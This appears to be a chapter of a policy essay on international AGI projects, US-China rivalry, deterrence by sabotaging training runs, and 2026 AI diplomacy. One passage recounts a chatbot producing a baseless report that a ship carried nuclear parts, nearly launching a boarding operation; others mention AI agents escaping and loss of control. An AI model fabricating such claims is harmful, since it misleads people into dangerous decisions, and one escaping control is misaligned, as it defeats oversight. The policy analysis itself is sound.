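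The most detailed recent design is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. Its draft treaty has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and votes, and the other eight would hold 15 per cent between them. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Members would need the project's approval for any training run a thousand times larger than the limit in MAGIC.

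Other proposals are named after CERN, the laboratory near Geneva where European countries share particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, describes a "CERN for AI" that a small group of companies and countries would start and others would join. Brundage wants the members to make chips and data centres secure first, then work on safety together, and only then combine their efforts to build more powerful systems.

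The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, uses the same name for a more modest project. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposes a European laboratory that would study how to make AI trustworthy and help Europe's AI industry catch up. The centre's later blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, would give control of the laboratory to its member countries. The first members would be the EU, its closest neighbours and partners such as Britain and Canada.

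| Design | Members | Control | Private developers | Frontier AI elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Open to all states, perhaps led by the United States and China | Member states | No large training runs | Banned |
| Belfield | United States and democratic allies | Mainly Washington | Partners in the project | Gradually starved of new chips |
| Forethought | Nine founders, with others free to buy shares | United States has 52 per cent of votes | Contractors and shareholders without votes | Members need the project's approval |
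| Brundage | A small coalition at first, eventually all countries | Undecided, with wide public input | Pool resources step by step | Allowed at first |
| Centre for Future Generations | EU and close partners | Member countries | Provide some funding and use the research | Continues |

The European laboratory would add a competitor to the race. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project for "bridge powers" that would also add one. Bridge powers are countries other than the United States and China that could pool their chips, data and researchers. These plans may benefit Europe or the bridge powers, but they would not make either superpower safer from the other.

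### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed an exclusive project for nuclear energy in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. A group of officials and scientists led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspectors could not police national nuclear programmes, because the same plants could supply either power stations or bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Any such plant run by a country would then break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. MAGIC would simplify checking in the same way, because any large training run outside the consortium would be a violation.

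Acheson and Lilienthal's group also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would still have theirs and could respond.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added a provision that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

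Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then negotiate controls. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners and given up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after disposing of them, the Americans would have known how to make more. The Soviet Union also expected the United States and its friends to have most of the votes in the new authority, and without a veto it could not have blocked punishments against itself. Gromyko also objected to foreign control over part of the Soviet economy.

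In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949.

Stalin might have refused any plan. His scientists were already working on a bomb with the help of stolen American secrets, and he had little reason to stop. So the failure is weak evidence that no joint project between rivals can work, but it does show that the timetable matters, because if the leader keeps its advantage until the end, the rival has to trust it throughout.

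AI might be easier in this respect, because the United States and China both already have advanced models and each could give something up at the start. Brundage points out two further differences. AI began in companies rather than armed forces, which may make a civilian project easier to imagine, and supplies might be easier to control. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes a machine essential to producing the most advanced chips, whereas North Korea built nuclear weapons on a comparatively small budget.

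### Intelsat

Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, is the best example of a joint project that included a private company and made money. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces Intelsat back to 1962, when the US Congress created a company, COMSAT, to set up the system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies could buy half of COMSAT's shares, and the public the other half. The US president appointed three of its fifteen directors. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat. COMSAT represented the United States and managed the satellites.

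Each member's stake in Intelsat depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which negotiators estimated mainly from international telephone traffic. A country with 5 per cent of the traffic would provide about 5 per cent of the capital and have about 5 per cent of the votes. Members paid to use the satellites and earned a return on the capital they invested. They also had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Their companies received contracts in proportion to each country's investment, as long as their bids were competitive on price and quality.

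The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes in Intelsat, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For a few of these decisions, another 8.5 per cent was enough if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these few decisions but not block them. In practice most decisions were unanimous. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

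Tying ownership to use was fair to the members that paid for the system, but it did little to redistribute the gains. A country with few telephones had a small stake and so a small return. An AI project that followed the same principle would give most of its income to the countries that already use AI most.

The bigger limitation is that Intelsat was part of the rivalry with the Soviet Union. President Kennedy took up the idea of a global satellite system while looking for ways to win the space race, and his government wanted to reach developing countries before communism did. American officials kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because they feared the Soviet Union would delay the talks. A voting system based on international telephone traffic would also have given the Soviet Union very little say. In 1971 the Soviet bloc set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, which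 remained small.

That split did little harm, since a second telephone system threatened nobody. The armed forces also had their own satellites, so Intelsat's members never had to share their most secret technology. A second project to build AGI would be much more dangerous, because the two projects would race each other.

### Whether to admit the rival

Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable" because China could steal the technology, which is far more useful to armies than particle physics. The allied partnership would instead extend current restrictions on chip sales to keep China behind. If this worked, the allies would gain the kind of lead that states are supposed to avoid seeking under common security.

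China might still find an allied project less frightening than a purely American one, because it would be hard to persuade allies and companies to join a surprise attack without somebody objecting or giving it away. Belfield also suggests that the project could show China edited versions of its risk assessments and eventually admit inspectors. But these advantages depend on the allies being willing and able to restrain Washington. A Chinese planner would notice that Washington makes the final decisions and that several allies rely on it for defence.

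Forethought's proposal tries to make room for China. Taiwan would not be a founder, which might make it easier for China to join later. Even as an outsider, China could buy access to the project's models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, as long as China stopped training frontier models without permission. It would also receive some of the 10 per cent of shares that the treaty reserves for countries that follow the rules. Half of these shares are divided equally among countries and half by population, so China would get about 1 per cent of the project. By comparison, China has about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the United States about 75 per cent, according to the Paris Peace Forum's summary of the blueprint for bridge powers.

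China could join and buy more. But even if it bought all 23 per cent offered to later members, the founders would still have 67 per cent, just over two-thirds, and could outvote it on every question. This is close to what the Soviet Union rejected in 1946. Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, which may well be right. On that assumption, China would be asked to give up an independent programme for a minority stake in an American-led one.

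Under MAGIC, the United States and China could found the project together, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that admitting more countries makes secrets harder to keep. They suggest that many countries could join the ban on outside development while only a few took part in the most advanced research. This might satisfy a country with no frontier programme, which would gain safety and a share of the benefits. The arrangement would not help with the two main rivals, since each would insist on taking part in that research.

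Some technical measures could make such a project safer for both the United States and China. Forethought proposes encrypting a model's weights and dividing them among the founders, so that the United States could not unlock them alone. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only with every party's approval. If the United States and China each held a key, neither could use the finished model without the other. But these measures would protect only the weights and the chips, not the training methods that researchers learn. A member that left the project with better methods could use them on its own chips.

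A joint project could limit that loss by starting with less sensitive work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a project in which leading researchers would work only on safety, and Brundage would also put security and safety before more powerful systems. Brundage suggests that companies could commit 1 per cent of their computing power, then 3 per cent after others had matched them, so that no company took a large risk at once. The United States, China and Russia are rivals, but all three belong to ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. However, fusion power has not yet given anyone a military advantage, and cooperation on AI would become harder as the work became more valuable.

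Another way is to stop the race first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a global project as one possible way out of an agreement that has already limited frontier development. Everyone outside the project would remain under the original limits, so the project could proceed slowly. After a few years of restraint, each side's secrets might also be out of date and worth less to the other. This seems the most promising route to a project that includes both rivals. But it requires them to have already agreed on restraint and learned to check it, so they would need to achieve common security before they could start the project.

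### The cost

Governments would have to spend a great deal to keep up with private companies. In 2024 Belfield expected a frontier training run to cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, and the computers for it to cost about ten times as much. Juijn and colleagues estimated that their proposed European laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years, including €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips and €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised roughly twice that total, which had seemed ambitious when it was proposed.

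Juijn and colleagues reply that Europe should fund several approaches that companies neglect, such as systems that developers can mathematically prove safe, rather than try to beat American companies at their own methods. That is a sensible use of a smaller budget, but it depends on a scientific breakthrough that may not come. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, calls European efforts to reach the frontier massively underfunded and says their supporters have no plan for protecting a project from both American pressure and voters at home. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also concludes that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of the AI industry.

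The objection is much weaker against a project that includes both leading countries, which have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A true monopoly would also have no rivals to outspend, and its members could spend less than their companies do now because they would no longer be buying chips to stay ahead of one another. However, private owners hold most of the money and chips, so the project would have to deal with them.

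### What to do about the companies

A government could buy the companies, but Belfield estimates that this would cost trillions of dollars. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.75 trillion when it went public. Seizing the companies would lead to lawsuits and political opposition. It could also hurt many people besides the companies' founders, since technology firms made up about a third of the S&P 500's value in 2024, and much of that value rested on hopes for AI.

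Belfield would therefore use the supply of chips to draw companies in. The project would have first, and perhaps eventually exclusive, access to the newest chips, and would sell them on once it had moved to the next generation. Private developers could join the project, adapt its models for their customers or train smaller models of their own. No law would forbid them from competing. But a frontier developer without new chips would soon fall behind the frontier, so its shareholders would lose about as much as under a ban and would probably fight the plan just as hard.

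Forethought proposes offering companies contracts to do the work and letting them buy shares in the project. Something similar happened with Intelsat. AT&T had planned its own satellite system, and although Congress chose a different one, AT&T became COMSAT's largest shareholder. But AT&T could also fall back on its enormous telephone business, whereas an AI developer's value depends mostly on models it has yet to build.

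The project could compensate companies with shares instead of cash. In Forethought's design, only 23 per cent of the shares are available to later members and companies. If Anthropic's shareholders received all of them, the project would have to be worth $7.6 trillion for them to break even at the first-day price, with nothing left for OpenAI or Google. A global monopoly on AGI might be worth that much or more. But its value would depend on selling powerful systems soon, so compensation in shares would bring back some of the commercial pressure the project was meant to remove. The owners would have a reason to object whenever the project stopped to work on safety.

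Some companies might join willingly. Brundage thinks they could prefer a joint project to nationalisation or very strict regulation, and it would give them contracts and prestige. This is more plausible for a company that expects the government to step in anyway than for one that thinks it is winning. The companies would need permission under competition law to work together.

### Leaks and slow decisions

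If anyone suggested sharing AI research with other countries, American officials would probably remember Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists who gave the secrets of the American bomb to the Soviet Union. Fuchs was a German refugee who had become a British citizen and come to the United States with the British team. Belfield replies that the United States already shares sensitive intelligence with close allies. AI companies are not very secure either. In 2024, none of them met the third of RAND's five security levels, so they could not be confident of stopping criminal gangs, let alone foreign governments.

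A joint project could be better protected than that, with air-gapped computers, windowless offices and intrusive checks on staff. Many AI researchers would hate working there, and some would leave. The project would also put everyone's best ideas in one place, so a single spy could do more damage. Brundage suggests dividing the secrets among separate teams, but admits that too much division could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

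International organisations can also be slow. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor about ten years later, but they now expect research to begin in 2034. Belfield worries that a project run by consensus would reach deadlock, which is one reason for giving the United States the final say. Intelsat's founders moved much faster, reaching an agreement two years after Congress acted, partly because they left the hardest questions for a later treaty.

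How much a delay matters depends on who is outside the project. An allied project that took a year to approve a training run could fall behind China. If the project had a monopoly that countries respected, a year's delay would sacrifice some growth and some medicines but give researchers more time to make the system safe. Forethought thinks that even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

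### Concentration of power

A joint project that no rival could overtake would also be one that nobody could easily resist. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any one of the states that created it. Belfield acknowledges that merging perhaps four leading developers into one would concentrate power further, but notes that a few very large companies already have most of it.

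Brundage proposes keeping the computers in one project but spreading the power to decide what the project does. The most important decisions would need broad agreement, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them. Forethought's plan relies more on physical obstacles. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut them all down with a kill switch. The rules would also forbid building an AI that was loyal to one country or person.

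These safeguards would make it harder for one government to take over, but it is unclear how long they would last. Half of the data centres would still be in the United States, and the project would have to decrypt a model to run it there. A government determined to seize the system might disable the switches first.

Forethought's treaty would be temporary, and members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's founders made a similar promise and kept it. Their permanent agreement took effect in 1973, capping the American vote at 40 per cent and removing COMSAT as manager of the satellites. The United States had reason to accept a smaller role because it had expected its lead to shrink as other countries learned to build satellites. If AGI made its lead grow instead, it would have much less need to make such concessions.

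## The case against common security for AI

A lead that kept growing would threaten common security itself as well as joint projects. Palme reasoned from the fact that neither superpower could make itself safe, whatever it built. If AI let one state make itself safe alone, that state would no longer need its rival's restraint, and sharing benefits or involving companies would not change that.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead in AI could give a country a decisive military advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence will work like billions of scientists and engineers and compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. His example of a technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, with about as many troops and tanks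 as the American-led coalition and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI rapidly improved itself.

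Aschenbrenner doubts that nuclear weapons, which Iraq lacked, would save a rival. Better sensors could find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived.

He therefore calls a safety treaty "fanciful". Governments that feared superintelligence would also realise that a lag of a few months could become permanent, and each would expect the other to break out of the agreement. Breaking out might not take long. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving a limit on training, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct.

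Aschenbrenner also thinks that a large American lead would make AI safer. A country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead learning to control its systems, but a two-month lead would leave almost no time for this. The United States could then use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress. In its 2024 report, which Katzke and Futerman quote, the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

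### The danger of seeking a decisive lead

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that the American project would give the United States a decisive advantage. They argue that China would then expect to lose its nuclear deterrent permanently, so it would have reason to attack before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited.

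On their account, the United States could avoid this danger in only three situations. First, China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. Second, China might not know how far the American project had got, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Third, China might think it could still win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

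This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's safety argument. A comfortable lead would give American researchers time, but it would also give China the least hope of catching up and the most reason to attack. Better protection against spies would increase this danger, because stealing American research is a peaceful way for China to keep pace.

Katzke and Futerman's own example showed that a government might still see racing as the smaller danger if it expected China to build a superintelligence anyway.

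The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any lead would be decisive. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a strike on a nuclear rival would have to destroy nearly every weapon at the first attempt, without a rehearsal under real conditions. The rival could also disconnect its command systems from outside networks, deploy decoys, choose its method of attack by tossing a coin, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance. As long as some of those cities remained exposed, invading the rival would be too dangerous, however good the attacker's drones were.

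A critic can always imagine an AI that could defeat each of these measures. Fearon thinks policy discussion becomes almost impossible if people may assume AI has any power the laws of physics allow. If AI could brainwash a country's leaders, for instance, he doubts that the nuclear balance would be among the country's five biggest problems.

If Fearon is right, AI leaves mutual nuclear vulnerability in place, and there is much less reason to race for dominance. But this would also weaken Katzke and Futerman's argument that losing control of the system would threaten the state that built it, because that argument relies on AI giving a decisive advantage. A defender of common security would then need separate grounds for fearing loss of control. Fearon takes no considered view on loss of control. He is more worried that AI will help small groups make biological and other weapons, and he thinks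 the United States and China could have a common interest in preventing that.

Leaders could still start a war over an advantage that does not exist if they believe it does. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. Sarah Kreps thinks the long uncertain period before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Brundage replies that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's case for openness is stronger than her case for speed, since rivals could reveal more about their systems without building them faster.

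### Deterrence by sabotage

China's incentive to attack an American project could itself prevent a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would threaten its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of the AI, so it should expect them to sabotage the attempt.

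Rivals could start by spying, then secretly tamper with training data or weights. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think that missiles would probably be unnecessary and that defence would be impractical. A very large underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and spies and hackers could still get in.

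Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a race and a voluntary halt. Satellites would easily spot an American Manhattan Project for AI, and China would not wait for it to succeed. A voluntary halt would forbid many abilities that armed forces want, and without verification and a threat of force, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. In a race, fear of losing might lead officials to accept very high risks. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that officials in an AI race might accept a more than one in ten chance of losing control.

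The earlier game shows how sabotage could help. When the gain from racing is 5, a state that cheats scores 12 if nobody notices and 8 if its rival finds out and races too, so an agreement needs a 50 per cent chance of timely discovery. If the rival instead sabotages the project and leaves the cheating state with 3, a 22 per cent chance is enough.

However, deterrence works only if the rival is willing to carry out its threat of sabotage. The rival could join the race and score 8 points, or sabotage the project and keep the 10 points from joint restraint, minus whatever it loses to retaliation. It would choose sabotage only if it lost less than 2 points to retaliation, or less than 1 if the gain from racing were 6. Larger gains from racing therefore weaken deterrence as well as agreements, unless the rival expects to lose the race, as Hendrycks and colleagues assume.

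Sabotage also requires a harder judgement than nuclear retaliation. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but to deter an AI project, a government would have to decide when a commercial training run had become a bid for dominance, then strike first, in peacetime, at a company whose computers might also serve hospitals. Because training runs sometimes fail by accident, a saboteur could hide its work, but a government might also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. Mueller notes that threats of punishment work poorly when nobody can be sure who was responsible.

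States have not always attacked programmes they feared. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. When states did attack, the results were mixed. The Stuxnet computer virus delayed Iran's uranium enrichment without ending it, and after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear programme to secret sites.

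Deterrence would take a good deal of cooperation to keep stable, although Hendrycks and colleagues say it can begin without long negotiations. They compare this cooperation with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences so that both would remain vulnerable. States would similarly agree not to fortify their data centres. They would make clear which acts of sabotage they might carry out and in what order, and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reported only whether a site was complying. Eventually several states might share an off-switch.

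Much of this resembles Palme's programme. The rivals admit that they are vulnerable, negotiate limits and check compliance. Deterrence by sabotage is therefore more a starting point for common security than an alternative to it, as nuclear deterrence was in 1982. The two approaches still differ on why states would keep their promises. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on force, while Palme wanted a shared interest in survival to replace it. Katzke and Futerman come close to combining the two by suggesting that fear of war may be enough to enforce an agreement.

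If sabotage did turn out to be easy, that would also rebut Aschenbrenner's argument, because no state could build a decisive lead undisturbed. But if states' vulnerability depends on an agreement, it can end when one of them withdraws. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences.

### Refusing international control

The Trump administration objects to international control of AI in principle. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. That September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that regulation could hamper innovation,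 according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

There is a good case against common security for AI. A world authority would have enormous power and no voters to answer to, and governments that censor their own citizens would help write its rules. The rules might also bind democracies more tightly than authoritarian states, because American journalists and courts could expose American cheating, while the Chinese government could suppress news of its own. If the authority made a mistake, no country would be free to try something else.

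These are strong objections to a global monopoly on AI development, but common security doesn't require one. Palme expected sovereign states to negotiate with each other, and the SALT agreements limited missiles without any central authority. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance. A fear that China would cheat more easily is a reason to insist on good verification, and would justify refusing an agreement without it.

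Trump objects to new domestic regulation of AI as well as to international bodies. He said in September that he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI, and described the Justice Department as the main guardrail (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). If he does not want to restrain American companies for America's sake, he has little restraint to offer China. This is a policy choice, though, and his administration had restricted two of Anthropic's models in June.

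### Rules on behaviour

Another group of critics would regulate what states do with AI instead of limiting what it can do. They can cite Vaynman and Volpe's argument that checking AI's capabilities would expose too many secrets. An example from the Cold War is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships or manoeuvre dangerously close to them. Neither navy gave up any ships, and a captain could see for himself if the other side broke the rules.

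On AI, states might promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and to warn each other when an AI agent escapes. Such rules would cost companies little and would not require inspectors in data centres. The United States and China agreed on the first in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the summits of late 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

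An incident in the spring of 2026 shows both the appeal of such rules and how hard they are to write. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on AI talks between China and the United States, recounts a CNN report that cited four sources. During the war with Iran, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had gathered to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and had the operation called off. The Pentagon declined to comment.

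A simple rule that humans must take part in military decisions would not have prevented this. Humans ordered the operation, and carrying it out would have satisfied the rule. A second person helped by checking the evidence, so a useful rule would have to say how much checking is enough. Such a rule would also be hard to verify, because China could see Americans boarding a ship but not whether anyone had questioned the chatbot first.

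These rules also come too late for some dangers. A government could follow every rule about using AI and still train a system it could not control. A duty to report accidents during testing would help a little, because it might warn other countries of a growing danger before a worse accident, but it would not require anyone to stop the work that caused the first one.

### What the United States and China did in 2026

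The American and Chinese governments held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society notes that it did not continue after the change of American president. Trump and Xi agreed to start again when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Some Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington had asked for the new talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported. They pointed to AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries. A government that believed this would see little need to offer concessions.

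On 20 September, the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for eight hours in New York. Trump and Xi then held a summit in Washington. Afterwards both governments announced, in nearly identical words, a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a "communication channel" for AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The American statement uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

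An exchange of views commits nobody to anything, so the dialogue is consistent with every position in this debate. The incident channel is better evidence for common security, because a government has little reason to want one unless it thinks that an accident or misunderstanding involving AI could endanger it. But people who favour regulating behaviour also recommend such a channel. Neither arrangement limits what either country may build. According to Mills, Greer said that the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments".

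Huxiu suggests a link between the channel and the cargo ship, because CNN published its story two days before the New York meeting. Neither government has confirmed the link, and they had been planning to talk about AI since May. The same commentary said the channel was still a concept in late September. The two sides had not agreed on who would decide what counted as a serious threat to national security, or whether one country could set the threshold for reporting alone. China wanted equal treatment. The dispute is a small version of the problem of defining parity.

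Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition. The next day, Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

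No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Without a text, nobody can say what would break the agreement, including whether "major" would cover an operation to board one cargo ship. The agreement still counts slightly against the view that Washington rejects all shared rules. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), but he said the two countries needed guardrails.

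Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own chips. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported.

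The chip controls are the clearest evidence in 2026 for the view that the United States seeks security through advantage. But they fit the older American policy of staying ahead in technology generally as well as they fit a race for the decisive advantage Aschenbrenner describes. They also don't rule out an agreement, since the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the SALT talks. Greer said that chip controls were not on the agenda in September, so the two governments could at least discuss accidents without first settling their main dispute. Palme had argued for keeping such talks separate from other disputes when he rejected linkage.

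The accusations of copying also count both for and against common security. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The talks in New York went ahead twelve days later. The accusation shows how little Washington trusts Chinese developers, and distrust makes restraint harder. But if China can narrow the gap by copying, an American lead may be small and temporary. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes a lead of seven months, which is closer to the two months that Aschenbrenner says would leave no margin for safety than to the two years he would like.

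### Warnings as a limited form of common security

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents. Neither agreement removed any weapons, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing. But in making these agreements, each government accepted that its own safety depended partly on what its enemy knew and believed, and it gave up some secrecy to keep its enemy better informed.

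By this standard, an AI incident channel can count as a limited form of common security, covering accidents and misunderstandings without restraining the race. It falls short of common security in the full sense because Palme's doctrine also requires rivals to stop seeking superiority, and neither government has offered to. By late 2026, the channel between the United States and China had not met even the limited standard. The 1971 agreement described which accidents a government had to report, but in September the United States and China were still arguing about what an AI incident was.

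A channel could still prepare the way for further cooperation. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The hotline is modest support for this, since the first SALT agreement came nine years later and many other things had changed by then. Better evidence would be a government using the channel to its own disadvantage, by reporting an accident that its rival had not yet noticed. Even Australia, an American ally, waited three months to hear of the Medicare breach.
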